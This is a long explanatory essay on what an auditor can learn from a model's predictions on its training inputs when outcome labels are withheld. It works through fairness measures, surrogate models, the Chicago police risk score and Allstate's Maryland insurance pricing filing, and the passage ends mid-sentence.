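# What a model's predictions on its training inputs reveal when outcome labels are withheld

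## What the auditor has and what is missing

A predictive model is a program that takes facts about a case and returns a guess about something its user does not yet know, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Developers train the model by giving a learning procedure many past cases and the recorded result of each. The procedure adjusts the model until its guesses come close to those results. The facts about each case are the inputs, and the recorded result, such as repaid or defaulted, is the outcome label.

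Outsiders rarely get full access to a model they want to check. Sometimes a regulator, litigant or researcher has only the inputs the developer trained on and the model's prediction for each, without the outcome labels or a way to run the model on new cases. These inputs and predictions form the prediction table, which has one row per training input. Each prediction may be a class ("approve"), a single number (an 83% chance of repayment), or a score vector, which lists the model's probability for every class. The table can also lack some input columns, which matters in the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants.

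### Three richer kinds of access

With outcome labels, an auditor could count the model's mistakes. With query access, the ability to submit new inputs and see the model's predictions, an auditor could raise one applicant's income, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the prediction changes. An auditor with only a table of predictions can make that comparison only if two rows happen to differ in income and nothing else, and in a table with thirty columns they usually don't. With access to the model's internals, especially its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), an auditor could study the calculation itself.

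*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access gives the auditor the whole system, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, training data and other material about the model. The prediction table does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It provides less than black-box access because the auditor cannot choose the inputs, but it includes the training inputs, which many black-box auditors never see.

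Most of Casper and colleagues' objections to black-box audits apply more strongly here. They warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. A developer who hands over a prediction table has supplied every test case, and so knows them all in advance.

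The auditor's setting, a fixed table of training inputs and predictions, is also unusual. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that organisations generally either let others query a model and see its outputs or give no access. A fixed table fits neither case, which may partly explain why so few studies match this setting exactly.

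### Eight loan applicants

Statisticians call a quantity "identified" if it has the same value in every possibility that fits the available data. A small example shows how much of an audit depends on whether a quantity is identified.

For example, a lender's training data might include eight past borrowers, four in group A and four in group B. The lender knows whether each borrower repaid or defaulted. The auditor sees only each borrower's group and the model's prediction, where "approve" means that the model predicts repayment. The last two columns of the table below show two sets of outcomes that the auditor might imagine for these borrowers.

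| Applicant | Group | Prediction | Outcomes, version 1 | Outcomes, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | approve | repaid | defaulted |
| 2 | A | approve | repaid | defaulted |
| 3 | A | approve | repaid | defaulted |
| 4 | A | refuse | defaulted | repaid |
| 5 | B | approve | repaid | defaulted |
| 6 | B | refuse | defaulted | repaid |
| 7 | B | refuse | defaulted | repaid |
| 8 | B | refuse | defaulted | repaid |

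The model is right about everyone in version 1 and wrong about everyone in version 2. The approval rates are 75% for group A and 25% for group B in both versions, because computing them doesn't require outcomes. So the approval rates are identified but accuracy is not, and it could be any multiple of 12.5% from 0% to 100%. Each of the eight people has two possible outcomes, which makes 256 possible sets of outcomes, and all of them fit the table equally well.

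An auditor can reject version 2 by knowing that no sane training procedure produces a model that is wrong about every case it trained on, but that knowledge is not in the table. Outside knowledge like this often makes an audit possible when the table alone is not enough, and auditors need to state it when they rely on it. In the extreme case, an auditor who knew that the model fitted its training data perfectly could read the labels off the predictions. For some training methods, the labels can be derived from the predictions by algebra.

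Weaker knowledge of the outcomes narrows the range of possible accuracies but doesn't reduce it to a single value. Suppose the lender discloses that seven of the eight people repaid. If the model approved the one defaulter, it was right only about the other three approvals, for an accuracy of 37.5%. If it refused the defaulter, it was right about that refusal and all four approvals, for an accuracy of 62.5%. The auditor still can't tell which is true, but can rule out perfect accuracy.

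### Fairness measures with and without outcomes

The standard measures of fairness divide the same way. Demographic parity (also called "equal selection rates") requires the model to approve the same share of each group. An auditor can check this with only the predictions and each person's group, and the lender's model fails by a wide margin.

The auditor needs outcome labels to check for equal error rates or calibration. Error rates are equal if, across groups, the model refuses the same share of people who would repay and approves the same share of people who would default. The model is calibrated if its scores match repayment rates in each group, so that about 80% of the people given an 80% chance of repaying do repay.

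The auditor also can't tell from the table whether the two groups have equal error rates. The rates are equal in versions 1 and 2 (all zero in version 1, all 100% in version 2), but a third version with the same table combines version 1's outcomes for group A with version 2's outcomes for group B. In this version, the model is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B. Everyone it approved in A repaid, and the one person it approved in B defaulted.

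The approval rates of 75% and 25% show that the model treated the two groups differently. That is enough for an auditor who thinks unequal approval is itself the harm, but one who thinks the harm lies in refusing people who would have repaid can't yet tell whether there was any, because the outcome labels are missing. In version 1, the lender could equalise the rates only by refusing people who repaid or approving people who defaulted. In version 2, the model refused three members of group B who all repaid. Equal rates wouldn't prove much either, since a model that approved people by coin toss would have them on average.

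### A law that asks for no outcomes

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an audit of the first type. It bars employers from using software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the formulas. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group to get an "impact ratio". In the department's worked example, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample instead of the selection rate. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and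 by the two combined.

None of the required figures involves an outcome. The rule defines a prediction as an expected outcome, such as a candidate's "likelihood of success", but nobody has to check whether the candidates succeeded. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead of the law's "bias audit" because these audits measure only one specific type of bias, against a narrow set of groups. The law also sets no pass mark, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*, a study of 116 of the published audits. Many readers apply the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from federal employment guidance that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

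Even the figures that can be calculated without outcomes require data on who is in which group. The department's example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were women whom the tool turned down, the women's ratio would fall from 0.98 to 0.81. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing demographic data could often bring real tools' ratios below four-fifths. The city's audits also differ from a prediction table in that their rows normally come from employers' use of the tool on real candidates, not from the developer's training data.

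The law is still in force, though enforcement has been weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller reviewed 32 companies' audits and found at least 17 potential problems where the city had found one. Enforcement may become stronger, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money and staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists no amendment to the hiring-tool rule. The rule takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a federal form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce. In December 2026 the federal civil rights agency voted to stop requiring such reports, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*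 (2026). The city may eventually need another source for its categories, but the arithmetic would stay the same.

### Why confidence on training inputs proves little

A prediction table often contains very confident predictions. These can result from overfitting, which means fitting the training data more closely than new data from the same source, so they are not reliable evidence of a good model.

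If the lender had lost its records and filled in "repaid" or "defaulted" for the eight borrowers by tossing a coin, a sufficiently flexible model could memorise all eight rows. It would match every recorded label with close to 100% confidence, but would do no better than a coin toss on the next eight borrowers. A model that had found a reliable pattern could produce the same near-certain predictions on the training rows. The auditor therefore cannot determine accuracy on new cases from the table either. Outcome labels for the training rows would not help here, since both models match all of them. The auditor would need labelled cases from outside the training data and the model's predictions for them.

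Low confidence is a little more informative. A model that hovers around 50% on rows it trained on has probably not memorised them.

### Membership, when the list is already known

Overfitting can make a model behave differently on inputs it was trained on, and an investigator can use that difference to identify them. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given input was in the training data (a member) or not (a non-member). The simplest version sets a confidence threshold and classifies any input above it as a member. A more elaborate version uses shadow models, which the investigator trains on data of known make-up to learn how the outputs differ between members and non-members. According to a summary by Grosse and colleagues, the attacker needs the candidate records and the model's outputs for them, but not the training data or the weights. A prediction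 table contains roughly those records and outputs.

Every row of a prediction table is supposedly from the training set, and membership inference offers a way to test whether that is true. A developer might hand over a cleaned-up list, or pad the real one with cases the model never saw. A confidence of 97% means little until the auditor knows what confidence the model gives for similar people it did not train on. Without query access, the auditor cannot find this out unless the table happens to include some of those people. Shadow models can partly fill the gap if the auditor knows the training method and has suitable data. Omissions are even harder to detect, because if the developer trained on 10,000 people and handed over 9,000 of them, all 9,000 rows could pass the test.

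Membership also matters to the people in the rows. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a particular disease, learning that someone was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Publishing the table as a list of training cases, with identifiable rows, would disclose this directly, without any inference. Membership inference matters when the hospital publishes predictions for a mix of these patients and other people without marking which is which. Anyone who can match a row to a person can then try to infer whether that person was one of the patients.

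### Facts about the whole data set, and about the model

Property inference, which some researchers call distribution inference, means estimating a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of women, from a model's behaviour. An auditor whose prediction table has a column for sex can simply count the women. The method is of interest for facts that no column records, such as the share of borrowers who repaid, which sharply narrowed the range of possible accuracies for the lender's model in the earlier example. Grosse and colleagues, who use the name "attribute inference", describe attackers who have the model's weights and train a second model to infer the property from them. An auditor with only a prediction table has no weights and has to work from the predictions.

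Most auditors start by asking how the model uses its inputs. The usual tool is a surrogate, a simple, readable model (such as a short list of rules) that the auditor fits to the audited model's predictions to explain them. This requires no outcome labels because the predictions are the target. Auditors judge a surrogate by its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the audited model's on a stated set of inputs. For the eight borrowers, the rule "approve group A, refuse group B" matches six of the eight predictions, a fidelity of 75%.

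Adding income and savings columns to the table shows that the four borrowers whom the model approved all earn over $50,000 and have savings over $10,000, while the four it refused have neither. "Approve if income is over $50,000" and "approve if savings are over $10,000" each match all eight predictions. Both surrogates have perfect fidelity on these rows but describe the model differently, and the auditor cannot choose between them from the table alone. With query access, the auditor could submit an applicant with a high income and no savings, and the model's decision would contradict at least one of the two surrogates.

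## The Chicago police risk score: a surrogate checked against a known answer

Surrogates that fit a table equally well can disagree, so it helps to try the method on a case where somebody already knows the answer. The Chicago police risk score is partly such a case. In 2017 the city published scores for nearly 400,000 people, with data about each person, and named the eight inputs behind the scores, but it did not publish the formula.

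### The list and what the city released

The Chicago Police Department began using risk models in 2012 to predict who would shoot someone or be shot within 18 months, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions, and the first five produced the scores known as the Strategic Subject List. The department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not they were convicted. Gunshot victims with no arrest record got no score because the department had no identification number for them.

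The department fought to keep the list secret until it lost a long legal dispute with the *Chicago Sun-Times*, as Chicago magazine reported in August 2017. The public data set, the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, covers arrests from August 2012 to July 2016. It has one anonymous row for each of 398,684 people and a score from 0 (extremely low risk) to 500 (extremely high risk). The eight inputs are:

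- age at the latest arrest
- times the person was the victim of a shooting
- times the person was the victim of aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for narcotics
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- gang affiliation
- the trend in the person's recent criminal activity

Race and sex are also columns in the data, but the city states that the algorithm used neither.

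This is the closest public case to a table of predictions on training inputs, though the match may not be exact. The city describes the rows as data the algorithm "used" to create the score. That could mean the researchers fitted the formula to these people, or only that they ran a finished formula on them. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data sets used in fairness research, describes the data as material for developing the algorithm, which matches the first reading.

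Unlike a prediction table, the release includes outcomes. It marks who had been a "party to violence", meaning the victim or offender in a shooting or murder. Chicago magazine put the share at 3.6%.

The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019. The Inspector General had found the scores unreliable, partly because nobody updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. Neither the department nor its outside evaluator, the RAND Corporation, had evaluated versions 2 to 5, so the version whose scores are public was never officially evaluated.

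### Fitting one model to the scores and another to the outcomes

In *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2017) developed a method, which they later named Distill-and-Compare, for data sets that contain both a risk score and the outcome it was meant to predict. They fit one readable model (the mimic) to the scores and a second model of the same form to the outcomes, and looked at where the two disagreed.

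The mimic is a surrogate of a particular shape. Its estimate of the score for a person with inputs $x$ is

$$\hat{s}(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j h_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} h_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant and each $h_j$ is a curve for a single input. The curve for age, for example, gives the points that being 20 adds to or subtracts from the score. Each $h_{jk}$ is a correction for a pair of inputs, which would matter if, say, a narcotics arrest counted more for a teenager than for a 50-year-old. Statisticians call the model additive because the estimate is the sum of these parts.

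The fitting procedure chooses the curves that minimise the average squared error over the $N$ rows,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(s_i - \hat{s}(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

where $s_i$ is person $i$'s actual score. It builds each curve from many short decision trees, which split people with yes-or-no questions about one input (or two, for the pair terms), and each new tree corrects some of the error the earlier ones left. The resulting curves can bend and jump, which a linear model's straight lines cannot, and a reader can still plot them one at a time. A random forest, which averages many large trees, often fits more closely but does not break down into separate curves.

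Tan and colleagues give the mimic every column they have, including race and sex, even where the developer says the score ignores them. If the curve for race is flat, race adds nothing to the mimic's prediction of the score beyond what the other columns contribute.

The outcome model has the same form, but it predicts whether the person was involved in violence, and its sum gives the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of involvement. The auditor then subtracts the outcome model's curve from the mimic's. Suppose that, on a common scale, being 20 adds 0.9 in the mimic and 0.5 in the outcome model. The difference of 0.4 would suggest that the score overstates the risk of 20-year-olds relative to what happened to them.

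Some differences will be noise, so the method puts a 95% confidence interval around each one:

$$(h_j^S - h_j^O) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(h_j^S) + \mathrm{Var}(h_j^O) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_j^S, h_j^O)}$$

The superscripts stand for the score and outcome models. The covariance term is needed because both models learn from the same people, so an unusual sample shifts both curves together. Tan and colleagues estimate the variances by refitting both models on many random splits of the data, and they treat the difference as real if the interval excludes zero. Each interval applies to one value of one input, so an auditor who checks hundreds of values should expect a few false alarms, although the variance estimate is conservative.

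### Why the Chicago scores needed recalibrating

The subtraction only makes sense if both models are on the same scale. The outcome model's output is in log-odds, while Chicago's scores are in points with no stated meaning. If the log-odds of violence rose linearly with the score, the auditor could train the mimic on the raw scores and rescale the result. Tan and colleagues found roughly that pattern for two of the four scores they studied, but not for Chicago's. The rate of involvement in violence was about level for Chicago scores below 350 and climbed above that, so a 50-point increase from 400 changed the risk much more than one from 250.

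They therefore learned a curve that converts each raw score into one that lines up with the log-odds. The curve never goes down, so it keeps people in the same order of risk. It moves scores with similar outcomes closer together and scores with different outcomes further apart. They trained the mimic on the converted scores, which they could not have computed without knowing the outcomes.

Most people above the police department's threshold scored below the bend at 350. A department spokesman said that people came to its attention at 250 and above. Upturn, a research and advocacy group, counted 287,404 people above that line in June 2017, or 72% of the list. But only about a tenth of people scored above 345, according to *FlipTest* (2019), a paper on fairness testing that used the same data. Together, these figures imply that roughly 250,000 people were above the police threshold but in the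 range where a higher score meant little or no extra risk.

The outcome model looks very accurate. Its AUC was 0.95, meaning it had a 95% chance of ranking a randomly chosen person who was involved in violence above a randomly chosen person who wasn't. Guessing would give 0.5. Part of that accuracy may be circular, because one of the inputs is the number of times a person was the victim of a shooting, and anyone who has been shot is by definition a party to violence. Unless the data separate earlier shootings from later ones, a model can get some outcomes directly from its inputs.

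### Two checks against known answers

The cleaner of the two checks came from New York, where police could stop and search people on suspicion that they were carrying a weapon. Goel, Rao and Shroff proposed in 2016, in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, a score that officers could add up in their heads before a stop. They fitted a model to 18 reasons officers gave for stops, along with the precinct and type of location, and did not allow any reason to count against finding a weapon. Five reasons ended up with a weight above zero. Rounding to whole numbers left three of them:

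| Reason for the stop | Fitted weight | Rounded weight |
|---|---|---|
| The person had a suspicious object | 2.6 | 3 |
| The officer saw or heard signs of a crime | 0.8 | 1 |
| The person had a suspicious bulge | 0.6 | 1 |
| The stop was linked to a current investigation | 0.1 | 0 |
| A witness had made a report | 0.1 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues computed this score for 126,457 stops and gave the mimic 40 columns without marking the three that mattered. The mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, with an error that rounded to 0.00.

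This was an easy test, and a failure would have been alarming. The true score was an exact sum with no noise, every input was in the table, and a plain linear model passed too. The test also left out the terms for each precinct and location type that appear in the full rule Goel and colleagues proposed. The result shows that the method recovers the true score when that score has the same form as the mimic and every input is available.

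The Chicago score was harder to check because the real formula was secret, so the researchers could compare the surrogate only with the police's list of inputs. They fitted it to 16 columns of a fixed table, without querying the real formula. The surrogate put weight on the eight inputs the police had named and none on the other eight, which included race and sex.

The match doesn't show that the mimic has the weights right. Its typical error was about 17 points on the 500-point scale, or 16.5 with the pair terms. A plain linear model did almost as well, at 17.4, which suggests that most of the formula is close to a simple weighted sum. But a random forest had an error of only 14, so part of the relationship between the released columns and the scores must be too complicated for the additive form, and that part doesn't appear in the mimic's curves.

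### How much survives without outcomes

Withholding the outcome labels doesn't affect the mimic, and both checks still hold in substance. The New York check used no outcomes. In the Chicago check, recalibration changes the height of the curves but not which inputs the score depends on, because it only relabels the score.

An auditor without outcomes can't do the other half of the method, which is to recalibrate the score, fit the outcome model, and compare it with the mimic using confidence intervals. The mimic can show that the score gives a 20-year-old more points than a 40-year-old, but not whether outcomes justify the difference.

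Without the recalibration, a mimic of the raw scores mainly explains score differences that went with little or no difference in violence. This is because squared error counts a 20-point miss between scores of 200 and 220 as heavily as one between 430 and 450, and about nine-tenths of the people are in the flat range. The auditor couldn't know this, because the scores don't show where the flat range ends.

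### What others found in the same table

Within weeks of the release, journalists and advocates fitted their own surrogates, mostly to the raw scores. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) used a linear regression, in which the score fell by about 40 points for each decade of age. Having been the victim of a shooting or assault raised the score much more than arrests for weapons or drugs did, and gang affiliation barely mattered, although police often blamed gangs for the violence. Upturn also found that age dominated. *FlipTest* found the same using a least-squares fit with all inputs on a common scale, where age had a weight of about −50 and every other input had a weight of less than 10 in absolute value.

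The studies agree less well on how much of the score they can explain. Upturn attributed about 89% of the variance to age alone. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) explained about 80% with a linear model of all eight inputs. Adding inputs to a least-squares fit can't reduce the variance it explains, so the two studies must have used different rows, coded age differently or measured the share differently. Yeom and colleagues did drop more than 100,000 rows, keeping only Black and white people with complete records. The ranking of age first looks reliable, but neither percentage does.

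Upturn also ran into two problems with the meaning of the columns. One input, the "trend in recent criminal activity", is a number between −8.2 and 7.3 that the department calculated and never explained. A surrogate can show how much weight that number has, but not what a person would have to do to change it. Upturn counted 133,474 people on the list as never arrested, but the Inspector General said the department scored only people it had arrested. Upturn may have misread the table, whose three arrest inputs cover only violence, narcotics and weapons, so someone arrested only for speeding would have a zero in all three.

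The most serious challenge came from South Side Weekly, a local newspaper that interviewed the algorithm's designer, Miles Wernick. Its reporters had noticed a teenager with the maximum score of 500, which only 153 people had. He had four drug arrests and had recently been assaulted, but he had never been shot or arrested for violence. About 240 other people had similar records and lower scores. Wernick looked the teenager up in the full list and explained that many of the people arrested with him had been involved in shootings. According to Wernick, the algorithm had a second step that adjusted each score for the person's associates. It also gave more weight to recent incidents. The public table doesn't include people's associates or the dates of incidents.

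Other sources disagree about that second step. The Inspector General wrote that a training document listing co-arrests as an input was already out of date by version 5, the version the city released, and Upturn also understood that the department had dropped co-arrests. Tan and colleagues' test for missing inputs, which needs outcomes, found little sign that the Chicago data lacked an important input. But an average over 400,000 rows could easily hide an adjustment that mattered mostly for the few hundred people with the highest scores, who were the people the police cared about most. If Wernick was right, the mimic could identify all eight listed inputs correctly and still not explain the teenager's score.

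### Why leaving out race does not settle the matter

The mimic's flat curve for race supports the city's statement that race was not an input. Another method that also makes no queries did assign influence to race. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, measure influence by comparing one person with everyone else in the table. A feature gets credit when people who differ on it also have different scores, and closer neighbours count for more. In their two example people from the Chicago data, race had an influence of 39 for one and 25 for the other. For the first person, race scored higher than narcotics arrests, which were an input and scored 22. Having had any drug arrest in the past ten years, which was not an input, also scored 22.

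Sliwinski and colleagues' measure scores each column separately, so a column that is merely correlated with a real input also appears influential. The mimic fits all the columns together and gives race weight only for what the other columns leave unexplained. The joint fit is therefore the better guide to what went into the formula, and it gave the correct answer for Chicago. But it depends on the real inputs being in the table. If the city had withheld the gang column, race could have picked up some of its weight, because gang affiliation is the input most closely associated with race. Sliwinski and colleagues conclude that query access is needed to establish whether race is an input.

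A formula that never uses race can still produce different average scores by race. Suppose a score starts at 300 and adds 10 points for every narcotics arrest. If one group averages two such arrests and another averages one, the first group's average score is 10 points higher. A mimic would correctly put no weight on race, but the gap would remain. As with approval rates, an auditor who knows each person's group can measure the gap directly.

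*FlipTest* built a harsher version of this example from the Chicago data. Its classifier used only age and narcotics arrests, which correlate weakly with race (0.12), and deliberately gave the arrests too much weight. The researchers then trained a second model to turn each Black person's record into that of a similar white person. The classifier had called 3,683 Black people high-risk, but 1,290 of them became low-risk after this conversion. Only four people changed from low-risk to high-risk.

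The real scores showed much less of this. Yeom and colleagues searched their linear surrogate for proxies, meaning any weighted part of the formula that both correlates with race and accounts for a good share of the variation in the score. They measured correlation with race by its square, and share of variation by the part's variance as a fraction of the whole formula's. Among parts with a squared correlation of at least 0.01, the most influential they found had 88% of the formula's variance. That figure fell to 11% when the minimum correlation was 0.03, and to under 1% when it was 0.05. The complete formula has 100% of its own variance, so if their search found the true maximum, the formula's squared correlation with race must be below 0.01. The surrogate's scores were therefore almost unrelated to whether someone on the list was Black or white.

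But those are only the people on the list. Chicago magazine calculated that 56% of Black men aged 20 to 29 in the city had a score. They had one because the police had arrested them, and the Inspector General noted that the list's racial make-up mirrored that of the city's arrests. Comparing rows can't reveal this disparity because people the police never arrested aren't in the table, so the auditor needs population figures from elsewhere. The arrest counts also bring the problem into the scores, because an arrest that led to no charge or to an acquittal counted the same as one that led to a conviction.

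Tan and colleagues argue that dropping race from a model's inputs can make bias harder to find. If the outcomes a model learns from are biased, it can still learn the bias through other inputs that correlate with race, and each of those inputs then carries only a small part of the effect. Chicago's release included a race column, but auditors often have to guess race from other information. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that these guesses can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is.

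Wernick told South Side Weekly that he had tested the algorithm for racial bias and that people at the same risk got the same score whatever their race. That is a claim about calibration, so to test it an outsider would need dated records showing who was involved in a shooting after being scored.

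## Allstate's Maryland price filing: a surrogate built with no outcomes at all

Chicago's release at least recorded who had been involved in violence. In 2020 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, and Consumer Reports, a consumer group, analysed a table of car insurance prices that contained no outcomes. Allstate, a large American insurer, had given the table to Maryland's insurance regulator to support a new pricing plan. The journalists fitted a surrogate that used only three yes-or-no questions, and it put 99.69% of the customers set aside for testing into the right group. Most of that accuracy was easy to achieve, so the 2% of customers who faced large price rises provide better evidence.

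### What the filing contained

American car insurers file their pricing plans with state regulators, often marking the details as trade secrets. The journalists went through hundreds of Allstate filings and found only one with prices for individual customers. Allstate had made that filing in 2013 and supplemented it in 2014, after the regulator asked for more information. It covered 92,792 policyholders and gave three six-month prices for each:

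- the current premium, which the customer was already paying
- the "indicated" premium, which Allstate's new model of claim costs produced
- the "selected" premium, which Allstate proposed to charge

The table also gave the sex and birth date of the oldest driver on the policy, the pricing territory, the years with a previous insurer, and some intermediate steps in the price calculation. The journalists had no query access, no claims records and no record of which customers later left. Nobody could have recorded how customers reacted to the proposed prices, because the plan never took effect.

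Allstate proposed prices that differed from the indicated ones because it feared sudden changes would drive customers away. It used two "retention models" to predict how likely each customer was to stay. The filing does not show that these 92,792 customers were the retention models' training data. According to Allstate's *Loss Model Variable List*, an attachment to the filing, the company fitted both models to countrywide data from June 2011 to February 2012. Some of the Maryland customers may have been in that data, but the table doesn't identify them.

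The table doesn't contain the retention models' predictions either. In a letter to the regulator, Allstate described the selected premium as the result of an "iterative process subject to constraints", and the retention models were one part of that process, so any surrogate fitted to these prices imitates the whole process. The fitting would work the same way on a table of the models' actual predictions.

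### A straight line and the people it missed

The journalists dropped 70 rows that they could not match to census data, which left 92,722. They began with a linear regression of the proposed price on the other two:

$$\text{proposed} \approx -34.51 + 0.94 \times \text{current} + 0.12 \times \text{indicated}$$

This explained 99.4% of the variance in proposed prices, but most prices were easy to predict. Allstate proposed to change 98% of customers' prices by about 5% or less, so an auditor who guessed that every price would stay the same would also have come close for nearly everyone.

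The useful information was in the residuals, the gaps between the actual prices and the formula's estimates. One cluster of customers sat well away from the rest. The Markup gives the example of two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County, and one of them belongs to that cluster:

| | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Current price | $2,617.42 | $814.48 |
| Rise needed to reach the indicated price | 21.7% | 21.8% |
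| Proposed rise | 20.0% ($522.45) | 4.8% ($39.17) |
| Proposed price | $3,139.87 | $853.65 |

The formula estimates about $850 for the second man, which is correct to within a few dollars. For the first man it estimates about $2,810, which is roughly $330 too low.

When the journalists plotted the residuals against each customer's percentage change in price, the odd cluster turned out to be the customers with rises above 9.5%. They sorted everyone into three groups:

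| Group | Customers | Share | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease or no change | 48,700 | 52.52% | 0% to −0.5% |
| Small increase | 42,191 | 45.50% | up to 5.02% |
| Large increase | 1,831 | 1.97% | 9.5% to 20% |

No customer had an increase between 5.02% and 9.5%, so the line between small and large increases falls in a natural gap. The lowest current price in the large-increase group was $1,883.97, more than twice the median of $860.49 for all customers.

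### Three questions that sort the customers

The journalists fitted a single decision tree to find what separated the groups, whereas the Chicago mimic had combined many trees. Each split in the tree compares one column with a cut-off, and all rows that reach the same leaf get the same prediction. A single tree suits a rule that requires two conditions to both hold, and it is easier to read than Chicago's additive curves.

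The fitting procedure tries many cut-offs on every column and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting sets of rows least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity,

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of rows in group $k$. It is zero when all the rows belong to one group. For the three Maryland groups together it is 0.52. The procedure then repeats the search within each set until it reaches a limit, which here was a depth of three questions.

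The journalists gave the tree seven inputs: the current price, the indicated price minus the current price, the sex and age of the oldest driver, the years with a previous insurer, and the median income and racial majority of the customer's area. They fitted it on a random 80% of the rows and tested it on the other 20%:

| Tree's answer | Actual decrease or no change | Actual small increase | Actual large increase |
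|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease or no change | 9,730 | 31 | 0 |
| Small increase | 10 | 8,400 | 10 |
| Large increase | 0 | 7 | 356 |

On held-out rows, which were not used in the fitting, the tree was right about 18,486 of 18,544 customers, a fidelity of 99.69%.

### How much of the 99.69% came easily

The journalists defined the groups by whether the proposed price went up or down, and one of the tree's inputs nearly determines which. Allstate had told the regulator that the final price had to lie between the current and indicated prices, so when the indicated price is higher than the current one, the proposed price can only stay level or rise. Allstate reported 212 exceptions, all by less than 0.5%, caused by adjustment factors that moved in steps of 0.5%. The largest discount any customer got was also 0.5%, so the discounts may be little more than rounding.

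Splitting customers by whether they were due a price increase would therefore sort nearly everyone. A perfect split would cut the Gini impurity from 0.52 to about 0.04. If the tree had separated out the decreases and predicted a small increase for everyone else, it would have classified 18,137 test customers (97.8%) correctly but missed every large increase.

Finding the large increases is the harder test. The tree found 356 of the 366 in the test rows, a recall of 97.3%. It predicted large increases for 363 customers in total, so its precision was 98.1%. Picking customers at random would give a precision of about 2%. A very short rule reproduced Allstate's choice of whom to charge much more, even though Allstate's process used dozens of variables.

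The Markup summed up the rule in two thresholds. Customers who paid more than $1,883.97 and were due a rise of $381 or more would get increases of up to 20%, while customers who paid less would get about 5% at most. But 200 customers met both conditions and got only about 5%. Of these, 128 paid between $1,883 and $1,983. The other 72 paid more than that but were due rises between $381 and $609. Every customer who paid more than $1,983 and was due a rise of more than $609 got the large increase.

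If everyone with a large increase met both conditions, the published thresholds pick out 2,031 people, of whom 1,831 (90%) got a large increase. The tree's precision was 98%, so its own cut-offs were probably stricter than the published ones. The mix of outcomes near the thresholds also suggests that Allstate's process didn't use such thresholds and that something else decided the close cases.

Testing on held-out rows guards against memorisation, although a tree with three questions could hardly memorise 74,000 customers. It can't show that the rule holds for other states or proposals, because the test rows came from the same state and the same proposal. A similar split appeared in Louisiana, where Allstate (2015) broke down its proposed changes by the size of the indicated change in a letter to the regulator. Of the customers due a rise of 20% to 25%, about 77% would have got 5% or less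 and 17% would have got between 15% and 20%. The breakdown leaves out current prices, so it can't be used to test the Maryland thresholds.

### Did a high price cause the large rise?

The Markup concluded that Allstate had in effect built a "suckers list" of big spenders. The table is strong evidence that large rises went to people who already paid a lot, but much weaker evidence that their high premiums were the reason for the rises.

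The two 32-year-old men were due nearly the same percentage rise, but the first was due about $568 and the second about $178. The second man fell below both thresholds, so comparing the two doesn't show whether his small increase reflects his low price, the small amount he was due, or both.

Two 42-year-old women in Baltimore County are a better comparison, because both were due an increase of about $1,166. The one who paid $3,610.58 would have had an increase of about $706, and the one who paid $1,885.32 an increase of about $86. But the second woman is one of the 200 exceptions to the rule, since her price was $1.35 above the published threshold and she should also have had a large increase.

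Missing columns are a bigger problem, as they are in the dispute over COMPAS. Allstate listed the current premium as an input to both retention models, so it played some part. Both models also used the number of vehicles and drivers and an insurance score, and the renewal model used the customer's payment method and last three price changes. The table has none of these other inputs. A policy for three cars usually costs more than a policy for one, so the current premium could be a proxy for the number of cars.

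Even the columns that identify customers may mislead. Allstate used territory, birth date, sex and years with a previous insurer together as a substitute for a policy number, to look up each customer's adjustment. It told Colorado's regulator in 2016 that its choice of these four was "somewhat arbitrary".

The same letter suggests another reason why expensive policies might get the large rises. In Colorado, Allstate looked for the set of prices that would keep the most vehicles insured:

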